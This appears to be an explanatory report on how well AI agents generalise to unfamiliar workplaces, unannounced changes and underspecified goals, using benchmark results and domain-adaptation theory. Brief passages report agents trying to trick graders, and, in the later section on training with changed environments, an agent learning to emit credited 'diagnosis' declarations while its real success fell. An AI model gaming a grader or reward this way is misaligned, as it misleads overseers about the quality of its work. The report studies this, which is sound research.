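# Generalisation of AI models to new and changing conditions and to underspecified goals

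## What the milestone is

AI systems learn from examples, and generalisation is the ability to do well in situations that the examples did not cover. The leading systems of 2026 write working software, answer graduate-level science questions and pass professional licensing exams. But their success rates often fall when the surroundings are unfamiliar, when something changes while they work, or when instructions leave something unsaid. The milestone is a system that stays reliable under all of these conditions for weeks or months, without developers retraining it for each job. Some people think the lack of this ability is the main thing keeping AI from taking over whole jobs.

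### How developers train and test these systems

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers set these weights. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and gives the model broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of X-ray images. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. This is easiest on verifiable tasks, such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the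 result exactly.

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as a spreadsheet or a web browser, and seeing the results. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools and controls what information carries over between steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent always tests the model and harness together.

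The same guide defines the basic terms of testing. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success, each attempt at it is a trial, and the success rate is the share of trials that succeed. Because a model's output varies from run to run, one success is weak evidence. An agent that succeeds on 75% of trials has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times.

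The success rate also depends on which tasks the test includes. A system's distribution is the range of situations it meets and how often each occurs. In an invented example, an agent succeeds on 95% of familiar tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If the test follows the training distribution and only 2% of its tasks are unfamiliar, the agent scores 93.9%. At a workplace where half the tasks are unfamiliar, the same agent succeeds 67.5% of the time. The test score is accurate for its own mix of tasks, but it hides the agent's low success rate on unfamiliar ones.

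Agents can also rely on assumptions that happened to hold in training. If a folder was always writable in training, an agent that assumes it is writable does as well as one that checks. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents on command-line tasks under ordinary conditions, then again after breaking one assumption behind a strategy that had worked. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%, so the model that did better under ordinary conditions did worse under the altered ones. Singh and colleagues kept only alterations that defeated the original solution, so the drops are larger than random changes would cause.

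An agent's score depends partly on who builds the test. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) compared environments that two experts had built separately for the same task. Agents' pass rates differed between the two versions by 6.6 percentage points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents.

### The five conditions

Suppose an AI bookkeeper starts work at a firm it has never seen. The controller, who runs the firm's accounts, tells it only to "get the month closed". To close a month, a bookkeeper checks the firm's records against bank statements and other documents, enters expenses incurred but not yet paid, adds any other missing entries and produces the monthly reports. Halfway through, the firm changes its accounting software without telling the AI. The old program still opens and shows a ledger, but it no longer receives new invoices.

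The milestone is reliable performance when five conditions hold together:

1. The situations are new to the system: rare or absent in what developers trained it on.
2. The situations change during the work.
3. The goal is partly unstated.
4. Developers do no task-specific fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the very task the system will do.
5. Performance lasts for weeks or months.

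The task is new because the firm is unfamiliar. Its list of accounts, its contracts and its odd habits (such as always recording rent a month late) appear nowhere in the training data. A firm whose books had circulated for years as a teaching case would not count, however difficult its accounts were. Newness is hard to guarantee with real companies, so Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) invented ten for *APEX-Accounting* and screened every document against public sources to ensure that no model could have memorised it. Such firms are still only partly new, because they all follow standard American accounting rules. Situations can differ from the training data in several ways, and some differences are harder to handle than others.

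The change of software falls under the condition about change only because it comes halfway. If the firm had switched before the agent arrived, the new program would have been just another unfamiliar part of the workplace. The change must also break something the agent relies on. A redesigned login page would not count if the agent's method still worked. To meet the condition, the agent has to notice that the invoices have stopped, find out why, and continue in the new program without entering anything twice. *ClawMark* (2026), a test that spans several simulated working days, includes both announced and unannounced changes. The invented companies of Benchek and colleagues stay fixed at month-end, so an agent could perform perfectly there and still be unable to cope when the software changed.

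"Get the month closed" is an underspecified goal because it leaves open the intended result (which reports does the controller want?), the information needed (where are the card statements?) and the limits on permitted actions (may the agent correct last month's figures, or write to a supplier?). A good bookkeeper settles some of this from the files and asks about the rest. Success would not count if the brief listed every file, report and permission, because that would remove the difficulty, or if nobody could fill the gaps, because the agent would then succeed only by luck. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a banking test that leaves about the right amount unstated. The agent is asked to unlock a card and must discover from the bank's policy and the card's status that it is not allowed to.

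Ordinary tests leave most of this out because they need clear tasks and consistent grading. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed, and that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. Otherwise, agents fail because of flaws in the task. Benchek and colleagues likewise excluded tasks that need a human in the loop, and they acknowledge that this leaves out deciding when to ask a question, which accountants do constantly.

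The ban on task-specific fine-tuning still lets developers give the model as much general training as they like, including on accounting textbooks. But they can't train it on the firm's past closes or on thousands of imitations of them. Otherwise every new firm would need its own training project, and a good result would partly reflect the developers' work. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, also warns that training on feedback from particular environments can fit an agent too closely to them.

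The agent itself may learn by reading the firm's handbook, keeping notes and improving from one month to the next, as a new employee would. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) treats such learning as an update to the model's weights, to the memories and skills that its harness keeps, or to both. The definition here allows all of these, so long as the learning comes from the agent's own work. It is less clear what the harness may contain at the start. General accounting tools seem fine, but writing this one firm's procedures into the harness should count as task-specific fine-tuning, because it serves the same purpose. In tests by Benchek and colleagues, a harness modelled on that of the finance company Ramp raised scores by only 1.2 points on average, so general tools of this kind don't seem to be a large loophole.

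The last requirement is lasting performance, so closing the books correctly once is not enough, and neither is the best of several attempts. If the bookkeeper had a 95% chance of getting each month right, independently of the others, it would get all twelve months right only 54% of the time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated organizations for a working day and ran each day three times. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passed 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times. Its success rate on a single run was 68.2%, which would give about 32% for three in a row if every task were equally hard and every run independent. The actual figure is higher because the agent is more reliable on some tasks than on others.

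Repeating one day is still easier than working for months, because in real work mistakes carry over. If the bookkeeper puts a supplier's bills in the wrong account in March, April's comparisons are wrong too. *Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to real work by chaining five assignments in the same job, each of which the agent must pass to unlock the next. The best system passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed the whole chain in 23.3% of cases. To satisfy the condition, the bookkeeper would have to close the books month after month, remember what the controller corrected, and keep its earlier skills while learning the new software.

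### What the milestone is not

A model that can do many kinds of task does not necessarily have this ability. A model that translates, writes code and drafts contracts may have been trained on many examples of each. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, distinguish AI that can do tasks out of the box from AI that can learn to do them. By the definition above, a system that could only do bookkeeping would have the ability within that trade if it could do the work at any firm and through any change of software.

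Completing long tasks is also distinct from this milestone. Researchers often track progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But a long task can take place in familiar, unchanging surroundings with a fully stated goal, and it ends when the agent submits the result. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) makes this criticism of existing long tests, one of which keeps agents in a single environment for up to 72 hours. Xu and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an agent that must keep a service within its operating limits may need only a short run each week but remains responsible for the whole quarter.

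Accounting is a good field for comparing exam results with performance at work, because models passed its exams early. Benchek and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting qualifications in 2023. Three years later, they gave nine much stronger models month-end bookkeeping tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the graders' criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight tries. Most of the failures they examined in the top three models were reasoning errors, in which the model found the right documents but applied the wrong rule or figure.

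Those low scores call for caution because Benchek and colleagues selected tasks that three leading models had done badly on, and newer models have come out since. A low score also doesn't show that people would do better. Barres and colleagues cite an October 2026 post in which Mercor, the company behind *APEX-Accounting*, reports that AI now outperforms junior accountants.

### Degrees, and the comparison with people

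Each of the five conditions is a matter of degree. A firm can be slightly or wholly unfamiliar, an instruction can omit one detail or nearly everything, and a system can stay reliable for a week or a year. So it makes more sense to ask how far a system has got than whether it has passed. The natural reference point is a competent person after comparable onboarding. For the bookkeeper, this means a qualified hire with the same handbook, logins, access to the controller and number of weeks in the job.

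Barres and colleagues partly made this comparison. Their agents began the day with the standing material any newcomer to the role would get. Professionals then did some of the same workdays, most of them with an AI assistant. The average agent beat the professionals by 26 percentage points on technical checks. On checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, it led by 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the professionals were new to the company and worked on a clock running eight times faster than real time, so the result is probably a poor guide to how they would do after a month in the job.

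Goldfeder and colleagues reject human ability as the standard for judging AI. They argue that people are specialists, good at what evolution prepared them for and bad at much else (even the best human chess player is weak next to a computer), and that the better measure is how quickly a system learns new skills. This has some force as an argument about intelligence in general. But a firm that needs its books closed is choosing between a system and a person, so the person is the relevant comparison. That comparison can include speed of learning, since people also take time to learn a new job.

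## When a situation counts as new

Even a firm that an AI bookkeeper has never seen is only partly new. Its invoices still carry a date and an amount, and its debits still have to equal its credits. The difficulty of the job depends on which parts have changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe a task with two quantities. The input x is what the system sees, such as an invoice. The outcome y is the correct answer, such as the account where that invoice belongs. The distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and a distribution shift is any difference between that distribution in training and in use:

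p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y)

The joint probability of an input x and an outcome y splits in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), where p(y|x) is the probability of y given x. *Moment Alignment* (2025) lists the usual kinds of shift. They differ in which of these factors changes.

- In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The firm starts buying abroad and gets more invoices in euros, but each one belongs in the same account as before.
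- In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. More of the incoming invoices are fraudulent, but fraudulent invoices look the way they always did.
- In concept shift, p(y|x) changes. The firm decides to treat cheap laptops as expenses and no longer as assets, so an identical invoice now has a different right answer.

Covariate shift can lower a system's score even though the system hasn't changed. A system that is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones scores 94.3% if 2% of the cases are rare, and 81% if 40% are. Anyone who knew both success rates could have predicted the drop. But a test of 1,000 cases in the first mix contains only 20 rare ones, so the 60% figure could easily be off by 20 points either way. The forecast for the second mix would then range from 73% to 89%.

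The effect of label shift can also be calculated, though less obviously. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fraudulent invoices and 5% of honest ones. If one invoice in ten is fraudulent, two-thirds of the flagged invoices are fraudulent. If only one in a hundred is, that share falls to 15%. So p(y|x) has changed here too, but anyone who learns the new fraud rate can correct for it.

Concept shift is worse, because old data can't reveal it. A system that learned the old laptop rule perfectly is now wrong about every cheap laptop, and nothing on the invoice shows that the rule has changed. Someone has to tell the system about the new rule, or the system has to find out for itself.

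### What has to stay fixed

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. One of their examples is a spam filter that developers train on the email of one group of users (the source) and then give to somebody else (the target). For any classifier h,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The full version adds a small allowance for estimating d from a limited sample.

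The left side is the target error, the share of the new user's messages that the filter gets wrong. The first term on the right is the source error, the share it gets wrong for the original users. If the source error is high, ordinary training has failed, and the filter has learned little that would carry over to the new user.

The divergence d measures how much the two sets of email differ in ways that matter to filters of this type. Any two filters that the learner could have chosen disagree on some fraction of the source mail and some fraction of the target mail. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of filters. If some pair disagrees on 2% of the old users' mail and 22% of the new user's, d is at least 0.4. Estimating d takes no labels, because we can see whether two filters disagree without knowing which is right.

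The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier, the single filter that makes this sum smallest. If the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else calls spam, no single filter can classify them correctly for everyone, and λ is large. With a source error of 3%, a divergence of 0.2 and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 3% plus 10% (half the divergence) plus 4%, or 17%.

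The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms gives the bound.

The bound is a ceiling on error, so a system may do far better. For a large neural network it is usually uninformative, because a network that can draw almost any boundary between categories will push d close to its maximum of 2, and the bound then allows an error of 100%. The formula is more useful for showing what success depends on. A firm can check whether its invoices look different from the training data, but it can't estimate λ without correct answers from the new situation. A related bound in Tian's *Lecture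 2* (2024) has separate terms for changes in the inputs and in the labelling rule.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studied which assumptions are necessary for any learner. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates the results: neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough on its own, even when p(y|x) stays the same. If the divergence is small but there is no good joint classifier, the learner can be wrong more than half the time. Training a network until its internal features look alike in both situations is a popular remedy that can also fail. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues built a simple counterexample in which the features match and the source error is low, but the target error can still be high.

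A situation is most plainly new when its inputs never occur in the source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this case as an impossibility result. For example, two firms might have identical records until each buys its first annual software licence. One has a policy of spreading the cost over twelve months, and the other books small licences as an expense at once. A bookkeeper who has seen only the past records, however intelligent, will give the same answer at both firms and be wrong at one of them, because the records contain nothing about the difference.

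No system can generalise to arbitrary change. Something has to stay the same between the old situation and the new one, and the system has to rely on it. But these theorems apply to learners that are given no correct answers from the new situation, whereas a real bookkeeper can look some up in the policy manual. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed a learner that has a few correct answers from the target and minimises α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error. This weighted sum differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the example above, ½d + λ is 14 points, so weighting the two errors equally cuts the possible gap to 7 points, although relying on a handful of examples adds noise. It is therefore reasonable for the milestone to require a system to find out what has changed, but not to guess it.

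### Equal in training, different in use

Even when a good solution exists, training may not find it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a training process can often produce many different models that score equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Which one developers get depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights. These models can behave very differently from one another outside the training distribution.

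D'Amour and colleagues use as one illustration a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. A β of 0.4 with a D of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the model predicts a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once for the first pair and about 30% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

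In real data too, models that do about equally well on a standard test can behave differently under new conditions. Researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic records of mostly British people, each using a different choice among near-duplicate genetic markers. All 1,000 did about equally well on British test data. On people from other backgrounds, their performance varied far more, and a predictor's rank in the first group was only weakly related to its rank in the second (correlation 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The researchers also trained 50 copies of one image-recognition network that differed only in the random seed. The copies all scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, but their behaviour under shifted conditions still varied enough to matter.

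D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong solution. One skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so every well-trained copy would tend to rely on them. In the underspecified case, some copies learn the wrong solution and others don't, but they score equally well on the ordinary test. The two agents in the previous section, one that assumes a folder is writable and one that checks, differ in this way.

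Their word "underspecification" refers to a different problem from the milestone's underspecified goals. The eye-pressure predictors had a clear goal, but the training data left open which of many models would result. Developers can reduce that problem with more varied training and tougher tests. An underspecified goal is a gap in the assignment, as in "get the month closed", and it would remain however well developers had trained the system. The system needs to fill that gap by looking things up or asking the controller.

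### How a shift spreads through an agent's work

An agent's inputs depend on what it has already done, whereas a classifier's mistake on one input doesn't affect the next. If an agent misreads a request, it picks the wrong tool, the tool returns irrelevant data, and the agent plans its next step around that data. A small shift at the start can therefore take the agent further and further from the situations it was trained on.

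*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five components of a situation that can shift. With examples for the bookkeeper, they are the starting state (a messy opening ledger), what the agent observes (a screen that shows amounts in thousands), how its chosen actions are carried out (a button that now posts an entry instead of saving a draft), how the surroundings respond (a new approval step), and what earns a reward (a controller who cares more about speed than the last one did). Any of them can differ from the start or change during the work. In published benchmarks and small grid-world experiments, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods depended on which component had shifted, so success under one kind of shift is poor evidence of success under another.

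Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with language-model agents. They built a simulated service for looking up places in Beijing, with 12 tools for finding coordinates, phone numbers, districts, distances and ticket prices. They replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so that an agent had to use the tools instead of answering from memory. Questions took between one and six steps. They then trained two versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 6,050 examples, one by imitation of correct solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. They gave both versions 880 test questions, first under the training conditions and then with one thing changed at a time.

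| What changed | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 91% |
| Request comes wrapped in irrelevant chat | 75% | 61% |
| A tool has a new name with the same meaning | 79% | 90% |
| A tool keeps its name but no longer does its old job | 50% | 69% |
| A tool returns nothing | 55% | 63% |
| Same structure, but in a medical setting | 59% | 88% |
| Tools depend on each other in the reverse order | 40% | 44% |

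The table gives the accuracy Lv and colleagues measured at the end of training. Where they altered three tools in turn, the figure is an average. The agent trained by reinforcement learning was more robust than the one trained by imitation in most rows, and it kept almost all its accuracy in the medical setting. But irrelevant chat lowered its accuracy by 30 points, compared with 7 for the agent trained by imitation. The latter often relied on a tool's name and ignored its description, so it kept calling a tool whose new description ruled out the old use.

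Both agents did worst when a tool's input and output were swapped. In training, for example, one tool turned a phone number into a name, while its counterpart in the test turned a name into a phone number, so the agent had to plan different steps to reach the answer. The documentation stated the new order, but both agents often acted as if it hadn't changed.

A simulation could exaggerate such effects, so Lv and colleagues replaced one tool with a live service for driving distances and retrained both agents. They found the same pattern for the alterations they repeated. A bigger reservation is that the model dates from 2024, is far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and was trained narrowly for this one job. The results show how an agent can fail after such training, but they are a poor estimate of how often the best current agents would fail.

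### Easy questions in slightly different forms

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the leading models on much milder changes. It has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout but keep the same logic and difficulty. In the terms used above, this is a slight covariate shift. The models had no tools and answered each question six times.

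The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind it on single answers but fell to 63.0%.

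Astra nearly always failed on the same few questions and got the rest right every time. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get a question right four times in a row 91% of the time, but it did so 97.5% of the time. Most of its drop therefore comes from the variants, since it can solve three versions of a problem every time and consistently miss the fourth. This was common among the stronger models. In most of the families where they failed at all, they had trouble with only one of the four questions, and it was often the same question for models from different companies.

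About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping objects. In another 8%, which are more relevant here, the model gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the riddle's key condition had changed, or it accepted a false premise.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the scores. First, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so ordinary questions would produce fewer failures. Second, people working with pen and paper got only 90.8% of the original questions right, which is less than the best models did on single answers. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeats, so we can't tell from the exam whether the models are less consistent than people. But people and models did badly on different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost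 always got right, and had little trouble with counting objects, where the models were weak. Whether a variant seems trivial to a person is therefore a bad guide to whether a model will miss it.

### Does a model trained on nearly everything meet anything new?

Developers train the leading models on so much text and so many practice tasks that people disagree about what a good score means.

One side holds that generalisation is just wide coverage, with no separate ability left to invent. On this view, AI systems, like people, can handle a new case because the case resembles enough old ones. As training covers more of the world, fewer of the cases a model encounters will differ greatly from those it was trained on. The steady improvement of models is consistent with this view.

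The other side replies that wide coverage only hides a lack of generalisation. People learn from far fewer examples, which suggests they do something models don't. If a model succeeds only where somebody has already solved a similar problem, people will have to work out each new kind of problem first, and AI will then easily repeat the solution. High scores don't rule this out, because a system with very wide coverage and no ability to go beyond it would be expected to get them too. People have made the same argument about the puzzle tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where scores climbed as training came to cover similar puzzles.

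The two views make different predictions when a task calls for familiar skills in an unfamiliar combination. No training set can cover every combination. With 12 tools and six steps there are almost three million possible sequences, and Lv and colleagues had 6,050 examples. Most of those sequences are pointless, but the number of combinations also grows rapidly in any real job. The first view implies that a model trained enough on the parts, and on some ways of combining them, learns how to combine them in general, while the second implies that it will fall back on the combinations it was trained on.

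The reversed tools are such a case, and the results seem at first to support the sceptics. Both agents lost about half their accuracy. The agent trained by imitation scored between 13% and 17% on the reversed tasks at three of the four points where Lv and colleagues measured it, below the 20% that the model scored before any training on this job.

A further experiment suggests that coverage does more than hide a missing ability. Lv and colleagues added altered examples to the imitation training, in which tools had other names and descriptions, returned unexpected messages or failed completely. This recovered most of the loss on the reversed tasks. Most of that gain came from the examples that only renamed and reworded the tools. None of these taught the reversed order, so the training helped with a change it didn't cover, apparently because the agent could no longer rely on familiar names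 and had to use the descriptions.

At the frontier there is stronger evidence against the extreme form of the sceptics' view. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which AI helped to produce in November 2026. The problem was unsolved until then, so the proof can't have been in the training data, although many of the techniques surely were. But a search for a proof can fail many times and still succeed, because a computer can check each attempt. A bookkeeper usually has no comparable check that shows when the books have been closed wrongly. The proof therefore shows that models can reach new combinations, but not how often they get one right on the first try.

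The altered riddles in *Humanity's First Exam* bear on that second question, since a model has to apply a familiar kind of reasoning to a condition it hasn't seen in that context. The 18 models fell back on the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise in less than 1% of all answers. That is low for questions chosen to trip models up, although only some of them had a familiar version.

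On this evidence, the coverage side is closer to the truth about what models can do, but the sceptics have a point about reliability, which the milestone demands. A better experiment would train a model on every part of a job and some combinations of the parts, withhold other combinations, and check whether success on the withheld combinations rises as the model practises more of the others. Developers might train the bookkeeper on currency conversion, leases and mergers, then test it at a firm that has just taken over a competitor with leases in yen. If wider practice improved its work only on the combinations it had practised, the sceptics would be right.

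## Adapting to changes that nobody announces

A bookkeeper who joins a firm with odd accounts has to learn them once. If the firm switches software mid-month, the bookkeeper also has to stop relying on something that was true last week.

An agent needs to adapt when the rules of its environment change, not whenever something in it moves. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, obstacles on a grid move one cell at every step. An agent that knows this rule can keep planning around them, and has to adapt only if the rule changes, say to two cells at a time. Similarly, a bookkeeper doesn't need new methods just because a firm's bank balance changes every day.

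A change during the work can be harder to handle than a strange but stable workplace, because the agent has good evidence that its old method works. But the agent may also have a record of earlier conditions to compare with what it sees now.

### From the first sign to the finished task

Singh and colleagues break adaptation into steps. One of their tasks asks an agent to count the lines in some log files that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. In the changed version, the files hold the same text in a different encoding, which puts an invisible byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. An agent that adapts goes through five steps:

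1. It meets the change by searching the files.
2. It notices that something is wrong, because zero matches for all three words is suspicious.
3. It diagnoses which assumption failed by inspecting the raw bytes and recognising the encoding.
4. It revises its plan and decodes the files before counting.
5. It finishes the original task and writes the correct counts into a summary.

GPT-5.4-mini did all of this in one run. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also found the zeros suspicious in one of its runs, but repeated the same kind of search and reported that the words weren't there.

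An agent can sometimes succeed without diagnosing the change. In another task, a script failed to start because of a stray character in its first line, and an agent got it running by launching it in a different way, without finding the character. But this works less often. Grok-4.20 passed 64% of the time when it revised its plan after a diagnosis, compared with 20% when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 96% and 68%. Some of this difference may arise because obscure changes are hard both to diagnose and to fix.

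### Breaking one assumption at a time

To measure adaptation, Singh and colleagues needed pairs of tasks that differ only in one assumption that matters. Because random changes would often have no effect or make the task impossible, the researchers built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a pipeline that works backwards from successful runs. GPT-5.5 carried out every stage.

AGNI kept an original task if at least one of eight attempts at it succeeded. GPT-5.5 then read the attempts and listed what the working strategy assumed about what the agent would see, which tools it could use, what it could do with them and how the computer would respond. Next, GPT-5.5 proposed changes that would make one of these assumptions false, and built the changed environments. In one of them, the usual command for keeping a server running in the background fails to launch it, although other ways of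 starting the server still work. The instruction and the standard for success stay the same, so the instruction doesn't mention the change.

For each changed task, the original reference solution had to fail and a revised solution had to succeed, which proved that the task was still solvable. GPT-5.5 also had to solve the changed task at least once in eight fresh attempts. Every successful attempt had to include a real response to the change, and AGNI discarded the task if the model tried to trick the grader in any attempt.

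Singh and colleagues then compared three success rates. P_base is the rate on the original task and P_novel the rate on the changed one. P_disc is the rate on the changed task when the instruction states what has changed, but not what to do about it. From these they calculated

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

recovery fraction = (P_disc − P_novel) / (P_base − P_novel)

If an agent succeeds on 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed tasks, and 81% of the changed tasks when it is told about the change, its adaptation gap is 30 points and its recovery fraction is 21/30, or 70%.

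They tested seven models on three sets of tasks, with five runs of each task.

| Test set | Pairs of tasks | Seven-model average, original → changed | GPT-5.5, original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% → 53.4% | 97.0% → 74.5% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% → 37.6% | 93.2% → 71.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% → 39.8% | 88.8% → 79.7% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set. The average gap was smallest on Terminal-Bench 2, partly because the weaker models scored lower there even on the unchanged tasks and so had less room to fall. GPT-5.5 lost only 9.1 points on that set but more than 20 on each of the others.

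On the first set, disclosing the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. So most of the loss came from not knowing what had changed. The rest came from tasks the agent failed even when told about the change, because the changed environment was harder to work in or the agent chose a bad remedy.

### Where the agents get stuck

Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on the first set. By these labels, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed that something was wrong almost equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach, with at most superficial changes, at least once in 40.7% of runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8%.

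These figures suggest that the two models differ mainly in what they do after noticing a change. Grok-4.20 lost about 20 points because it didn't notice the change and another 33 between noticing and revising. GPT-5.5 lost about 19 points before noticing but only 3 afterwards, because it nearly always found a way around the problem once it realised something was wrong. GPT-5.5 also assigned the labels behind these figures and could favour its own style of reasoning, but the overall success rates differ widely too (74.5% for GPT-5.5 and 35.5% for Grok-4.20).

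Changes are hardest to notice when they produce no error message, as with the bookkeeper's old accounting program. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 400 tasks in which a tool either visibly broke down or returned a wrong answer in the right format, such as a negative stock count. The fault could affect one call or last for the rest of the task. The agent had to try again, switch to another tool, or stop properly if no alternative existed.

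Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks when all tools worked, 49.0% with a visible temporary fault, and 27.0% with a visible permanent one. With silent faults it completed only about 6%, whether the fault was temporary or permanent. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar drop, from 71.3% with working tools to 6.8% with silent temporary faults.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that warned the agents about tool failures. When the faults were silent and temporary, success rose to 27.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, still far below their normal rates. The models could evidently catch many of the bad answers, but didn't check for them unless prompted. The warning barely affected performance when the tools worked, so an employer can add it with little downside.

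### Training on changed environments

Ordinary training gives an agent little reason to check its assumptions, so Singh and colleagues tested whether training on changed environments would help. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 terminal tasks. In some versions, half of those tasks were changed ones from AGNI. The table gives results on the Endless Terminals test set, which shares no tasks with the training data. The last column divides success on changed tasks by success on original tasks.

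| Training | Original | Changed | Gap (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, plus predicting the terminal's output | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Half ordinary, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Each task in both its ordinary and changed version | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
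| The same, with the agent stating the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary training raised both scores but widened the gap between them from 29 to 46 points. The last column shows that the model kept a fifth of its success under changed conditions both before and after training. The gap therefore grew because the model had more success to lose, and isn't evidence that training made it more rigid. Adaptation did improve when half the training tasks were changed ones. The model then kept about half its success, and it did just as well on the original tasks.

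Asking the agent to state whether each action was meant to execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify helped further. Rewarding it for such behaviour was less successful. One reward scheme gave extra credit for trying new fixes after a failure and a declared diagnosis or revision. The agent learned to produce the actions that earned credit, declaring a diagnosis or revision soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

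It is uncertain how widely this finding applies. AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned to expect the kinds of change AGNI makes. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, training on both versions of each task raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 24.6% to 35.5% on the first test set, but it is still small by 2026 standards.

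### How much the gap proves

AGNI chose tasks that GPT-5.5 had already solved. Some of those successes were lucky, but that luck doesn't raise P_base or inflate the gap, because the reported scores come from separate runs. AGNI also required a success on the changed version, which removed the most difficult changes and probably made the gap smaller. Both requirements favour GPT-5.5 over the other models, because they exclude tasks that it never solved.

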